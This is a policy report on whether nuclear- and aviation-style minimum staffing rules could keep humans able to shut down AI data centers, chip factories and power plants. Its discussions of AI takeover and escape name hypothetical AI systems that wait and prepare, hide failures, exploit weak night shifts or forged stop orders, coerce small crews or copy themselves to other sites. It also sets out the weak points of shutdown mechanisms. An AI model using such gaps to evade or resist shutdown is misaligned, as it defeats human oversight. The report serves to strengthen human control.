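# Nuclear and aviation staffing rules as models for AI data centers, chip factories and power plants

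## What staffing rules do and what they would be asked to do for AI

A minimum staffing rule legally requires a stated number of qualified people to be on duty whenever a facility operates. The best-known examples are in nuclear power and aviation. A commercial reactor may not run without licensed operators in its control room. A regulator has examined these operators and authorized them to work the controls, and it can punish them individually. An airliner may not carry passengers without a minimum flight crew. Both rules apply even on ordinary days, when the reactor or aircraft could probably operate without human help.

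A similar rule for artificial intelligence would bar any large AI data center from running unless qualified people who can shut it down are on site. If the crew fell below the required number, the company would have to stop the computers, much as an airline cancels a flight when it cannot find a second pilot. Legislators could write versions of the rule for AI chip factories and for the power plants that supply the data centers.

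Two legislative proposals from 2026 come close to this. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel worked with ControlAI, the campaign group behind *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, on a clause he tabled in Parliament. The clause, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, could give ministers the power to order a data center shut in an emergency that poses a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply, provide secure channels for the minister's use and hold regular exercises. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require the largest AI firms to maintain a "technical capability" to stop their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it, and could fine a firm up to $20 million for each day it defied the order. The bill appeared days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving two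 of its most advanced models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

Neither text requires anybody to be in the building. The American duty also falls on the firm that operates a model and sells access to it, so a landlord who only leases out the data halls would seem not to be covered. Both texts rest on the assumption that an order will reach someone or something that carries it out, whereas a staffing rule would put a person on site to do so.

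### The sites and the people

In this report, AI infrastructure means the data centers, chip factories and power plants that AI systems need to run and to be replaced. A data center is a building or campus full of servers on which companies train and run AI models. A chip factory, or fab, makes the processors that go into those servers. Facility staff are the people who run the building, power, cooling and hardware. The term excludes the engineers who build or monitor the models, who may work in another city.

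The effect of a staffing rule would depend partly on how it defines a facility. U.S. Congress' *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a Senate bill to halt new construction, defines an AI data center partly as the buildings and equipment on a single site, or on connected sites, under common ownership or control. If a staffing rule used that wording, a campus of ten halls could count as one facility, and one crew might satisfy the law for all of them.

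### The switch and the withdrawal of labor

Shutdown leverage is the practical ability to stop an AI system by acting on the equipment it depends on or by ceasing to run that equipment. People who want humans to keep this leverage often fail to distinguish between the switch, which lets someone present stop the system now, and withdrawal, in which people stop working and the site decays until the system fails.

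Data center staff can stop an AI system by cutting the power or by walking out. A technician who knows the electrical layout can cut power to a hall. If the whole crew goes home, the servers keep running until enough pumps, fans and power supplies have broken, and the time that takes depends on which parts fail first. Power plant staff have less control than it appears. They can trip a generator, which means shutting it down rapidly, but other plants on a shared grid may make up the loss, and data centers keep backup generators for power failures. Tripping a plant that feeds one site directly could have more effect. Chip workers can't stop a running AI system, because installed chips keep working after the factory stops. They can only stop making replacements, and a blog post by the research group AI Impacts puts the working life of the processors at about five to seven years.

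That post gives the plainest version of the withdrawal argument. Human workers run the power plants, replace broken parts and make the chips, and much of their knowledge is unwritten and passes from one engineer to another by apprenticeship. An AI system that killed everyone would therefore destroy its own means of support. The post considers several objections. One is that the system could learn all these skills, but it would have to test them first, and humans would detect secret chip manufacturing much more easily than secret intentions. Another is that it could enslave or persuade the skilled workers, but it would need a great many of them, spread over many countries. One reader replied that the post never looks at the problem from the AI's side, and so overlooks partial workarounds that a system trying to survive would find. That criticism seems fair, because the argument gives a reason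 why an AI system with long-term goals would wait, and it could prepare while it waited.

A minimum staffing law can preserve people's ability to switch a site off, since it keeps somebody near the breakers. It does little to preserve their ability to stop the site by withdrawing their labor. Suppose robots can do all the maintenance and the law still requires six people on site. If those six walk out, the site will keep running, though illegally. To keep withdrawal effective, a legislature would have to reserve some of the necessary work for people, which would be much more expensive.

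### How long people will be needed

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, has tried to make AI's dependence on human labor measurable. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. To keep running, such a population would have to repair its own power lines and buildings. To grow, it would also have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, and build new data centers and power stations.

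In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems. She wants someone to map the whole chain and track how the number shrinks, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep a hostile system going. This complicates the staffing proposal, since a law that holds each site at a small crew keeps someone there who can shut it down but also leaves a group small enough to bribe or threaten.

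In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra named three thresholds that help to date the loss of human leverage. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can barely produce something in it with no people at all. It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would speed it up. Today, removing the people would end all output in every major sector. In the industries that make and power AI, workers lose the ability to halt production by leaving at adequacy, when humans may still be doing most of the work and nobody has noticed a change. Staffing rules could preserve that ability past all three thresholds, but after supremacy every required employee would be a pure cost, and companies would have a strong case to bring to their regulator.

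Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee puts the chance below 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. They disagree mostly about the physical world. Lee points to the human hand, to robots that need repair after days of use, and to sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but have not. He also doubts that textbooks contain what fab workers know. Cotra replies that bad robot brains are a bigger obstacle than bad robot bodies, and that profit will push companies to train AI systems on the tasks that hold up chip production. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also treats chip factories as the main difficulty, but allows only about a year for building the whole apparatus. These estimates are too far apart for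 a legislature to plan sensibly around any one of them.

Cotra doubts that legal or cultural barriers would delay automation by more than a couple of years once the technology works, partly because the AI industry is not heavily regulated. A staffing law would add regulation, but whether it would cause a longer delay depends on how well such laws hold up under commercial pressure.

Workers can also lose leverage while the headcount stays the same. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage of rapid automation in which AI systems direct human laborers, before robots replace them. Cotra and Lee discuss an extreme version, in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. Lee hopes people would refuse to live like that. A site staffed this way would meet any headcount requirement, but its workers might not know which breaker feeds which hall.

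### Reasons to think the rule unnecessary or useless

Even if Lee is right that people will remain indispensable for decades, a law may still be needed to keep them on site. Lee does not argue otherwise. He expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of a job and a person to do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it. That person may visit a site only twice a week. Withdrawal would still be possible, but there might be nobody on site overnight who could turn it off.

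AI systems' dependence on human workers also protects against a takeover less than it seems to, because workers can be forced to keep the power on. Cotra herself notes that AI systems might take over and keep control while still relying on humans for physical tasks.

The British government's objection to a last-resort shutdown power is about geography. When it rejected the idea in September 2026, the Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*. A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a report reproduced in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, added that superintelligent systems built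 in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. The objection is convincing against a British switch for models that run abroad, but much less so against a staffing rule in the country where the data centers stand. Even there, a crew can stop only its own site, and a system with copies in other places would keep running. The government still supports the aim of human control. On November 30, Andy Burnham called on nations to support the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

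### Operate, notice, stop

A person required by a staffing rule can have up to three jobs: operating the machine, noticing problems, and stopping the machine. Pilots and reactor operators do all three, so the jobs are easy to mistake for one. For example, the pilot flying an approach also notices if it is unstable and breaks it off.

In a data center, noticing misconduct by an AI model and stopping it are jobs for different people. Facility staff operate the power and cooling, so they can stop the model if somebody tells them when. But they are badly placed to notice misconduct, because a chilled-water pump sounds the same whether the servers are drafting contracts or attacking a hospital network. The people monitoring the model might notice, but they may be a thousand miles away. The natural device is a stop order, an instruction from an authorized outside party that facility staff must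 carry out without judging the AI system themselves. The amendment in the UK Parliament takes this approach, leaving the decision to the minister and requiring the operator to comply.

The division has two drawbacks. Stopping the site depends on the order reaching the crew and on the crew being able to tell a real order from a forged one. The division also creates a job in which almost nothing happens, and people are poor at monitoring reliable machines. A sensible rule might therefore give the person who must stop the site some of the daily work of running it.

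### Rules against accidents, applied to an adversary

Legislators and regulators wrote the staffing rules for control rooms and cockpits to guard against accidents and human error. Both industries also guard against saboteurs and hijackers, largely through separate security rules. An AI system, unlike a failing coolant pump, might hide its failure, wait for the weakest shift or give the operator a plausible reason to carry on. The bill in the U.S. Congress covers such behavior by including, in its list of reportable incidents, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and a model's concealment of its capabilities or actions from a shutdown mechanism. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research organization on the safety of physical AI, warn that giving AI systems robotic bodies may make them much harder to shut off.

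A second pilot makes a flight safer largely because the same misfortune seldom disables both pilots, but a second technician adds little protection if both read the same forged message on the same screen. Experience with reactors and aircraft can show how well people stop machines that don't resist being stopped. People would probably do no better at stopping an AI that does resist.

### The six conditions

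A staffing rule works only if someone on site is able and willing to act in time. If a stop order reaches a data center at three in the morning, someone must be in the building, awake and sober. They must know that the order is real and which controls carry it out. They need the authority to act without waiting for an executive's approval. They must be willing to destroy a customer's work at the request of someone they don't know, even though they might lose their job for it. And they must finish before the system does what the order was meant to prevent.

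The rule fails if any one of the six conditions fails. As an illustration with invented figures, if each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together only about 74% of the time. An adversary that chose when to act would make the odds worse. An inspector with a staff roster can check only the first condition. Nominal presence is staffing that satisfies the rule on paper, although the people could not or would not act in time.

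The required speed varies with the danger more than any other condition does. A crew that needs twenty minutes to cut power to a data hall can stop a training run that has been going wrong for a week, but it may be far too slow to stop a model that is already copying itself to another site.

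## Who runs data centers, chip factories and power plants today

A legislator who wanted to require a crew at every AI data center would first need to know how many people work there now, and the public figures are poor. Companies mostly publish job totals to win permits, tax breaks or local goodwill, and they seldom disclose how many people are on site overnight.

### Headcounts at data centers

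One of the best recent staffing counts comes from the AI data center that Microsoft completed in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in 2026. Microsoft (2026) reported nearly 550 full-time employees on site in June, with more hiring to come. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) puts the power draw of the computing equipment at 369 megawatts, or about three employees for every two megawatts. That ratio will probably fall. Microsoft expects about 800 employees once a second facility next door is running in 2028, and Epoch AI projects 2,263 megawatts for the site by the middle of that year. If both figures hold, the site will have nearly three megawatts per employee.

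Job figures for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, vary widely with their source and purpose. The developers promised the city at least 57 full-time jobs, according to documents seen by Bloomberg News (2025), and the city gave the project an 85% discount on property taxes. The local development corporation expected 100 jobs from the first phase. Eight months later Oracle (2025), whose cloud business runs the computers, forecast nearly 1,700 jobs on site for the campus and a nearby expansion. The lowest figure is a contractual minimum and the highest comes from a promotional fact sheet, so neither is a count of actual workers. The minimum is very low for a campus of eight buildings. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for leave and training, so 57 people could fill about eleven posts.

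Ordinary data centers need fewer people. A California filing on CEQAnet, the state's database of environmental reviews, describes a three-level building with up to 92 megawatts of backup generation, 20 to 30 employees, and 12 to 15 visitors a day. In 2024, industry representatives told JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. Revelio Labs' *Not All Data Centers Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that colocation companies, which lease space to customers and maintain the infrastructure, employ more than ten times as many people per square foot as companies such as Google and Amazon do in the data centers they build for themselves.

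Anyone writing a staffing rule needs to know how many people work each shift. Atmosphere DC Dickerson Property Owner's *Petitioner's Statement in Support of Application and Statement of Operations* (2026), a developer's zoning petition, comes close to providing that number. It projects about 250 employees for a five-building campus in Maryland, with at most 85 on site at once, or an average of 17 per building. Most employees would work between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., but the petition gives no separate figure for the night.

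Older evidence suggests that night crews can be very small. Van Loo (2015), in *Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations*, recommended at least one or two qualified operators on site at all hours for data centers built to the two highest reliability grades. Van Loo worked for Uptime Institute, the company that defines those grades, and described three sites that fell short in different ways, though all three would have satisfied a law that only required someone to be in the building. One had two or three people on every shift, more than the institute usually saw, but only two people on the whole staff were qualified to operate the equipment. Another had good technicians who worked so much overtime that they showed signs of fatigue. The third had no technicians on shift, and its security guards watched the alarms and phoned for help.

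### What the staff do, and who can cut the power

Data center technicians replace failed computer parts, run cables and restart machines that software can't revive. Data Center Dynamics reported that Oracle at one point advertised at least 35 jobs for technicians at Abilene, plus several for night technicians, three for site leads and one for a physical security manager. Electrical and mechanical staff maintain the building's switchgear, batteries, generators, pumps and chillers. Guards control the doors, and Microsoft (2025) lists its guards in Wisconsin as contractors. Manufacturers' engineers visit to service the larger machines.

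Cutting power to a data center's servers is hard because designers try to prevent it from happening by accident. If somebody opens the breaker on the utility line, batteries carry the load at once and the generators start within seconds. To stop all the servers at once, a person has to open the breakers between the batteries and the racks, or switch off the battery system's output. Some halls have an emergency button that does this, but many operators avoid installing one because someone might press it by mistake. A technician without access to the switchgear can turn off racks one by one, which is slow in a hall with hundreds of them. Stopping the coolant pumps also works, since liquid-cooled servers shut themselves down within minutes when they overheat.

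Electricians and facilities engineers have the most practical power to shut down a data hall, and they are hard to hire. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 53% of operators had difficulty filling vacancies and that 38% lacked electrical skills, up from 25% in 2023. The Uptime Institute (2025) staffing survey found that turnover is highest among junior and mid-level operations staff and that the problem is worse at colocation companies. Overnight, the only person in the building may be a guard who has every key but doesn't know which breaker to open.

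The company that runs the model can also shut down servers from outside the building through software, as long as the software still responds to commands. The utility can disconnect the site from the grid, and a 2025 Texas law requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to install equipment that allows this to be done remotely in a grid emergency. If the site were disconnected, its generators would take over, and someone inside would still have to turn them off.

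### Remote control, automated cooling and robots

Much of the monitoring of data centers is already done off-site. The service company BCS monitors batteries and control systems at many client sites from one control center, according to an older Bisnow article, *AI Is Coming For Data Centers, But Not Quickly Enough*. About 11% of advertised jobs for data center technicians and engineers were remote in 2025, up from 6% in 2024, according to figures in IT Brew's *How automation is changing the human element in data centers*. These figures cover only advertised jobs, so the share of existing staff who work remotely could be quite different.

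Conventional control software adjusts fans, valves and pumps all day without human input. In 2018, Google went further and let an AI system directly control cooling at several data centers, though local operators could take back control. Most of the industry is still wary of giving AI this much control. Of the operators Donnellan and colleagues surveyed, 71% would let a trained AI system analyze sensor data or rank alarms, but only 31% would let it change settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits, and 16% would let it reconfigure electrical and mechanical equipment. The survey covers data centers of all kinds, so the companies building the largest AI sites may be more willing to give AI control.

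Robots are beginning to do some of the technicians' work. Meta is testing machines that swap cables, restart servers, reseat parts and cut power to equipment, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED. tbreak reports that the robots are slower than technicians and need people to open doors and guide them between buildings. One worker guessed that a good cable-swapping robot could replace up to 80% of some workloads. But Meta has found current robots unsuited to the heavy cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, according to Techstrong IT. Hardware designers may remove that obstacle before the robots improve. Robotics and Automation News' *SoftBank develops ‘robot-friendly’ server rack to enable automation at data centers* describes a rack that SoftBank built without cables so that robots can service it.

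The robots that control power are the most relevant to the ability to shut systems down, because they let someone far away perform physical actions that previously required walking to the rack. This helps an intruder as much as it helps a remote supervisor whose software commands have failed.

Remote staff are a poor substitute for people on site when the network fails. During Facebook's 2021 outage, the company had to send engineers to its data centers to restore service, and access controls meant to keep intruders out delayed them, according to Data Center Knowledge. Such controls could also delay a team sent to shut a site down.

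### Chip factories

A leading chip factory employs far more people than most data centers, though few of them handle the product. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, had more than 3,000 employees in Arizona in March 2025, a few months after its first factory there began volume production. Inside such a factory, vehicles hanging from ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of up to 25 silicon wafers from machine to machine. Software chooses the next machine and loads the right settings. A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps in roughly three months, possibly without anyone touching it.

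Chip factory operators who used to load the machines now often sit in a remote operations center, which may be on the same campus. From there they can pause a machine, hold a batch or reroute it. The people who remain on the factory floor mostly repair and clean equipment. Process engineers work out why measurements have drifted, and facilities staff maintain the supply of ultrapure water, gases and chemicals. Equipment makers also keep engineers at or near the factory. When the pandemic closed borders in 2020, ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, guided customers' staff through some repairs by headset, but the staff on site still had to do the physical work.

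Many people on site can stop production. The machines have emergency-off buttons, an operations manager can put every batch on hold, and facilities staff can shut off the power or gas. Restarting it is harder. In June 2019 a power failure of about 13 minutes disrupted production for weeks at the memory-chip factories in Yokkaichi, Japan, that Toshiba's former chip business shared with Western Digital. Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, lost power during the winter storm of February 2021 and did not return to normal until the end of March.

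A partial walkout causes much less disruption. When thousands of Samsung workers went on strike in South Korea in July 2024, the company reported no disruption to production. The union disputed this, and it focused the strike on an older line where people did more of the work by hand. Samsung had reasons to play down the damage, but the strike suggests that a highly automated factory can lose a good part of its workforce for days and keep running. To stop production, a walkout would have to include the maintenance engineers and probably the equipment makers' staff.

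### Power plants and the grid

An American nuclear plant typically employs 500 to 800 people, including armed guards and licensed operators who staff the control room day and night. Any of those operators can shut down the reactor by hand within seconds, and automatic systems can do it without them. Some developers of new reactors hope to run them remotely.

No other kind of power plant has nearly that many staff. A large gas plant that recovers waste heat may have two or three dozen employees, with only a few on each shift, one of whom can trip the turbines from the control room. Smaller gas turbines that run only when demand is high often have nobody on site, and a dispatcher starts and stops them remotely. The same is true of many hydroelectric dams. Solar farms and grid batteries usually have no permanent staff at all. Technicians visit to clean, inspect and repair them, and operators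 at a control center that may be several states away can disconnect dozens of sites. A minimum staffing rule for unstaffed plants would have to create on-site jobs that don't exist now.

Some data centers, however, will have their own power plants. Oracle says that on-site gas engines will power a Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, and that gas turbines will run another in New Mexico independently of the local grid. The operators of those plants could black out the data centers once the batteries and any other backup ran out, but a staffing law that covered only the data halls would not apply to those operators.

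The United States already requires the organizations that run the shared high-voltage grid to staff their real-time control desks with certified operators. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets this requirement in the mandatory reliability standards it writes under federal oversight. Operators must pass an exam to earn the certificate and complete continuing education every three years to keep it. Technicians at gas plants and electricians at data centers do not need the certificate.

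Certified grid operators can instruct a power plant to change its output, and the plant must comply unless it physically can't or the instruction would violate safety, equipment or legal limits. They can also order utilities to cut customers off. This is a close precedent for a stop order, because the person at the plant doesn't have to judge whether the grid is in trouble. But operators are trained and authorized to keep the grid reliable, so it would take new law to let them cut power to a data center because of what an AI model was doing.

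### How long a data center would run without people

If everyone left an AI data center and nobody came back to repair it, the servers would fail one by one, even if the grid, the network and the software kept working. A published failure rate gives a rough estimate of how quickly.

The best-documented failure rate is now rather old. In 2024 Meta described 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors. Training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 327 (78%) of those interruptions. Faults in the processors or their attached memory caused 220. If each of those 220 faults had permanently disabled one processor, Meta would have lost 1.34% of its processors in 54 days, or about 0.025% a day. At a constant daily rate *r*, the share still working after *t* days is *e*^(−*rt*).

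That calculation is too optimistic, because each server holds eight processors and one failed processor can put the whole server out of use. The table therefore includes two harsher assumptions.

| Assumption | After one week | After three months | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 220 faults disables one processor | 99.8% | 98% | 91% |
| Each of the 220 faults disables a server of eight | 99% | 83% | 48% |
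| Each of the 327 hardware faults disables a server of eight | 98% | 76% | 34% |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, since a remote restart clears many faults. Meta's engineers had to make significant manual interventions only three times in the 54 days, because software moved work away from broken machines. Without repairs, though, the number of working machines would keep falling. Newer processors might fail at a different rate, and a leak in a liquid-cooled rack could disable dozens of them at once.

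Even in the harshest row, a great deal of computing power remains. Epoch AI estimates that the Wisconsin site has the equivalent of 446,000 H100s. A third of that is about 150,000, or nine times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3, and running a finished model takes far fewer processors than training one. A withdrawal that relied on chips wearing out would be far too slow against a system that only needed to keep running.

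The electrical supply would probably fail first. Even with staff in place, 47% of the operators that Donnellan and colleagues surveyed had an outage with some impact in the past three years, and power problems were the leading cause. These problems usually came from battery systems, transfer switches or generators. An unattended site would also have no one to catch problems early. In Uptime Institute's older incident records, Van Loo found that maintenance and on-site technicians accounted for 42% of the incidents that data centers avoided, and spare equipment for 38%.

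A small grid fault might eventually shut down a data center with no staff. In July 2024, a damaged power line in Northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips, and about 1,500 megawatts of data center load switched to backup power. NERC's review found that some battery systems count such dips and, after three within a minute, move the site to its generators until a person reconnects it by hand. With nobody there, the site would burn diesel until its tanks were empty, even though the grid was working normally. Data centers commonly store enough fuel for twelve hours to a few days. The engines would last longer than the fuel. Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets* (2013) gives its standby models a maximum expected use of 500 hours a year, or about three weeks of continuous running.

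How soon cooling could fail depends on the design. Oracle says each building at Abilene needs about 12,625 gallons of water a year to maintain its sealed cooling loops, so an interrupted water supply would hardly matter there for some time. The Maryland campus would draw an average of 69,300 gallons a day from the Potomac River, so a blocked intake could stop it much sooner. Sealed loops still have pumps that seize, filters that clog and joints that leak. On-site gas engines are another weak point, because they need fresh oil and new spark plugs after at most a few thousand hours of running.

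A reasonable guess is that a large site with a reliable grid connection could run without staff for weeks to months before a serious loss of capacity, though a badly timed storm could cause one on the third day. Separate electrical systems for each hall would make a partial failure more likely than a total one. The company could also hire replacements or send in contractors long before the hardware failed.

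Data centers would stop much sooner if the people who run the power plants and the grid walked out as well. Nobody has tested this, but the grid would probably fail within days, as plants tripped and no one restarted them. A data center could then run only until the fuel in its tanks ran out. This is the kind of walkout that would really stop AI systems, but it would also stop hospitals and water pumps, so it is hard to imagine anyone choosing it except in a catastrophe.

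If everyone left, a chip factory would stop much sooner than a data center. Its machines halt when measurements drift out of range, many need cleaning or new parts after a set number of wafers, and its chemicals arrive by truck. Useful output would probably end within hours or days, and wafers left between steps would begin to spoil. AI systems already running would lose only their supply of replacement chips. Donnellan and colleagues found that operators now replace servers after about 41 months on average, well short of the working life that AI Impacts gives for the processors, so operators could delay replacement for a while.

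## Setting how many people must be present

A legislature that wants people on site must either decide how many or have someone else decide. American regulators set staffing in different ways. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, lists the required numbers in a table. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes aircraft manufacturers show that a proposed cockpit crew can handle the work, and separately requires airlines to carry at least two pilots. The FAA also sets staffing targets for its own control towers but often misses them, and supervisors work with whoever is on shift.

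### The reactor table

Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, federal rules required one licensed operator at the controls and a senior operator either on site or on call, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). A senior operator is licensed to work the controls and to direct other operators. The NRC published a stricter rule on July 11, 1983, which took effect on January 1, 1984.

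The new rule probably changed little at most plants. The NRC had already put most of the rule's substance into technical specifications, the operating limits attached to each plant's license, and expected the rule to codify them with minimal impact, according to its *Task I.A Operating Personnel*. Its staff had also surveyed practices at U.S. and foreign utilities, according to *Task HF1*. AI data centers have no comparable body of practice. A regulator could build one the same way, by writing crew sizes into individual permits for a few years before setting a general number.

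The table in 10 CFR 50.54(m) sets the crew by how many reactors are on the site, how many are running, and how many control rooms there are. The version below follows the reprint in the NRC's *Technical Basis for Regulatory Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests*, a 2004 contractor report. "2 + 3" means two senior operators and three operators on every shift.

| Reactors running | 1 reactor, 1 control room | 2 reactors, 1 control room | 2 reactors, 2 control rooms | 3 reactors, 2 control rooms | 3 reactors, 3 control rooms |
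|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 3 | 1 + 3 |
| One | 2 + 2 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 | 2 + 4 |
| Two | – | 2 + 3 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 5, or 2 + 4 if the two running reactors share a control room | 3 + 5 |
| Three | – | – | – | 3 + 5 | 4 + 6 |

A site with one running reactor therefore needs four licensed people on each shift. The rule, reproduced in the NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, requires one of them to be at the controls at all times and a senior operator to also be in the control room. The other senior operator and the other operator may be elsewhere on the site. The contractors describe the policy behind these numbers as having enough people to operate the plant safely, "plus one more, in case something happens to one of them."

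The staffing numbers in the table don't depend on the reactors' electrical output. Compared with a site that runs a single reactor, a site running two from one control room needs one more licensed person on each shift, and a site running two from separate control rooms needs three more. A site with every reactor shut down still needs at least two licensed people, because used fuel keeps giving off heat. Servers that have lost power don't need anyone to keep them safe, so an AI rule could let the crew go home once the site was off.

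A footnote to the table allows temporary deviations, such as when an operator falls ill during a night shift, within limits set in the plant's technical specifications. These typically give the plant two hours to bring in a replacement. If an AI rule had no such allowance, a company would have to shut a whole campus when one required worker fell ill or, more likely, would quietly break the law.

The table covers only a small part of the workforce. It sets no minimum for unlicensed staff, and other rules cover fire brigades and emergency teams, as the NRC's *Issue 175* explains. Unlicensed staff may not work the controls, which the federal regulations on eCFR define as equipment that directly affects the reactor's nuclear reaction or power level. Anyone who adjusts other equipment that may affect the reaction or power level must do so with the knowledge and consent of the licensed person at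 the controls. At a data center, the breakers between the batteries and the racks would be the obvious equivalent of the controls. A contractor who wanted to turn off a coolant pump would need the consent of the person responsible for those breakers.

### The cockpit test and the two-pilot floor

The FAA's certification rule for large airplanes, 14 CFR 25.1523, requires a minimum crew sufficient for safe operation but does not set a number. Whether a crew is sufficient depends on each member's workload, how easily each can reach and use the necessary controls, and the kind of flying for which the airplane will be approved. The manufacturer proposes a crew and must persuade the FAA that it is enough.

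Appendix D to Part 25 of the regulations lists what to examine: six functions that the crew must perform and ten factors that affect the workload. The functions are controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring the engines and other systems, and making command decisions. The factors include the number and urgency of the procedures, the concentration needed to diagnose a fault, the help that automation gives after a failure, and whether someone might have to leave their seat to deal with an emergency elsewhere in the airplane.

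Manufacturers usually start by comparing a new cockpit with one already in service. Pilots then fly the airplane or a simulator through realistic trips, including bad weather, busy airspace and equipment failures, while evaluators look for moments when the crew falls behind. The method can reveal a poor cockpit layout as well as a crew that is too small, and a manufacturer can fix the problem by redesigning the cockpit instead of adding a person.

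One of the ten factors is the incapacitation of a crew member, but it applies only when the operating rules already require at least two pilots. The workload test therefore doesn't determine whether an airplane needs a second pilot as a spare. For airlines, 14 CFR 121.385 requires at least two pilots, one of them in command. The FAA has certified some small business jets for a single pilot, but an airline operating one under that rule would still need two. If certification requires a larger crew, as it did when jets had flight engineers, the airline must carry that crew.

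Under the airline rule, one person also cannot meet the staffing requirement by performing two required functions at the same time if each needs a certificate. An AI staffing law would need a similar clause. Otherwise a company could send its night guard on a short course and count that person as both guard and electrical technician.

### How control towers are staffed

Air traffic control has no table like the NRC's. The FAA estimates how many controllers each of its 313 facilities needs, hires and trains to meet that number, and lets local managers decide how many work each shift. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, explains how the FAA's traditional model produces the estimates.

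The model starts with the time a skilled controller needs for each task. It uses those times to convert a year of traffic into the number of working positions that must be open in every 15-minute period, and then into eight-hour shifts that include meals and rest. The FAA plans for a day busier than about 90% of days. It multiplies the staff needed that day by an availability factor to allow for days off, leave, training and other duties.

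Two further calculations can raise the result. One finds how many controllers are needed to keep average time spent directing traffic to five hours a shift. The other starts from a minimum daily crew, which matters mainly at small facilities where traffic alone would justify almost no controllers. The FAA uses the largest number, then makes local adjustments.

On the day, a supervisor or a controller in charge opens and closes positions as traffic changes. When traffic is light, one controller can work several combined positions, within the limits of the facility's procedures. A tower can therefore stay open with fewer controllers. Some towers had only one person overnight until 2011, when the FAA ordered second controllers onto some midnight shifts. When combining positions is not enough, the FAA can slow the traffic or order overtime. The FAA reports in *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce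 Plan 2026* that overtime rose from 1.7% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2025, when it cost $259 million.

The plan, published in May 2026, sets a target of 12,563 controllers. In April, about 11,000 fully certified controllers were in place, 12% below the target. Another 4,000 were in training, including about 1,000 who had already been fully certified at another facility.

National totals don't show how much staffing varies between facilities. In September 2025, the center that handles arrivals and departures around New York had 112 certified controllers against a target of 160. Teterboro, a busy business-jet airport in New Jersey, had 16 against a target of 28, while Reading, Pennsylvania, had 17 against a target of 11. The National Academies found that since at least 2010, about 30% of facilities had been more than 10% below their targets and about 30% had been more than 10% above. A company with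 many data centers could likewise report adequate average staffing to a regulator while one site was understaffed every night.

The FAA has also lowered the target itself, which was 14,633 in the two previous plans, according to *Did Trump's FAA slash the staffing target for air traffic control?* (Tuquero, 2026). The older figure came from a model that the FAA had developed with the controllers' union. The new plan cuts the availability factor from 2.14 to 1.87. If nothing else in the calculation had changed, that cut would have lowered the target by about 1,840 jobs, to about 12,790, which is nearly nine-tenths of the total reduction. That share is only approximate because the FAA changed models at the same time.

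The controllers' union, NATCA (2025), said the country was about 3,800 controllers short and blamed the FAA's traditional model for the crisis. Against the new target, the shortage is fewer than 1,600 controllers, mostly because the target is lower, as the certified workforce has barely grown.

The National Academies preferred the traditional model but could not establish that either model was accurate. Their committee lacked the safety data, such as confidential reports of close calls, that might have shown whether facilities near their staffing targets were safer than those below them. The committee also found that from 2013 to 2023 the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers required under its own model, so a better model would have done little for towers with unfilled positions.

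### What each method protects against, and how to game it

A fixed number of people is the easiest staffing rule to enforce, because an inspector can arrive at 3 a.m., count the people and check their licenses. It also stops a company from cutting staff one by one until nobody is left, and a number that includes a spare covers an operator who collapses. Its weakness is that the required number can depend on what counts as a separate control room. Two running reactors with separate control rooms need seven licensed people per shift, but only five if they share one. Rebuilding a reactor control room is so expensive that few utilities would do it just to cut two people per shift, but a data center company could merge two control rooms by moving some screens.

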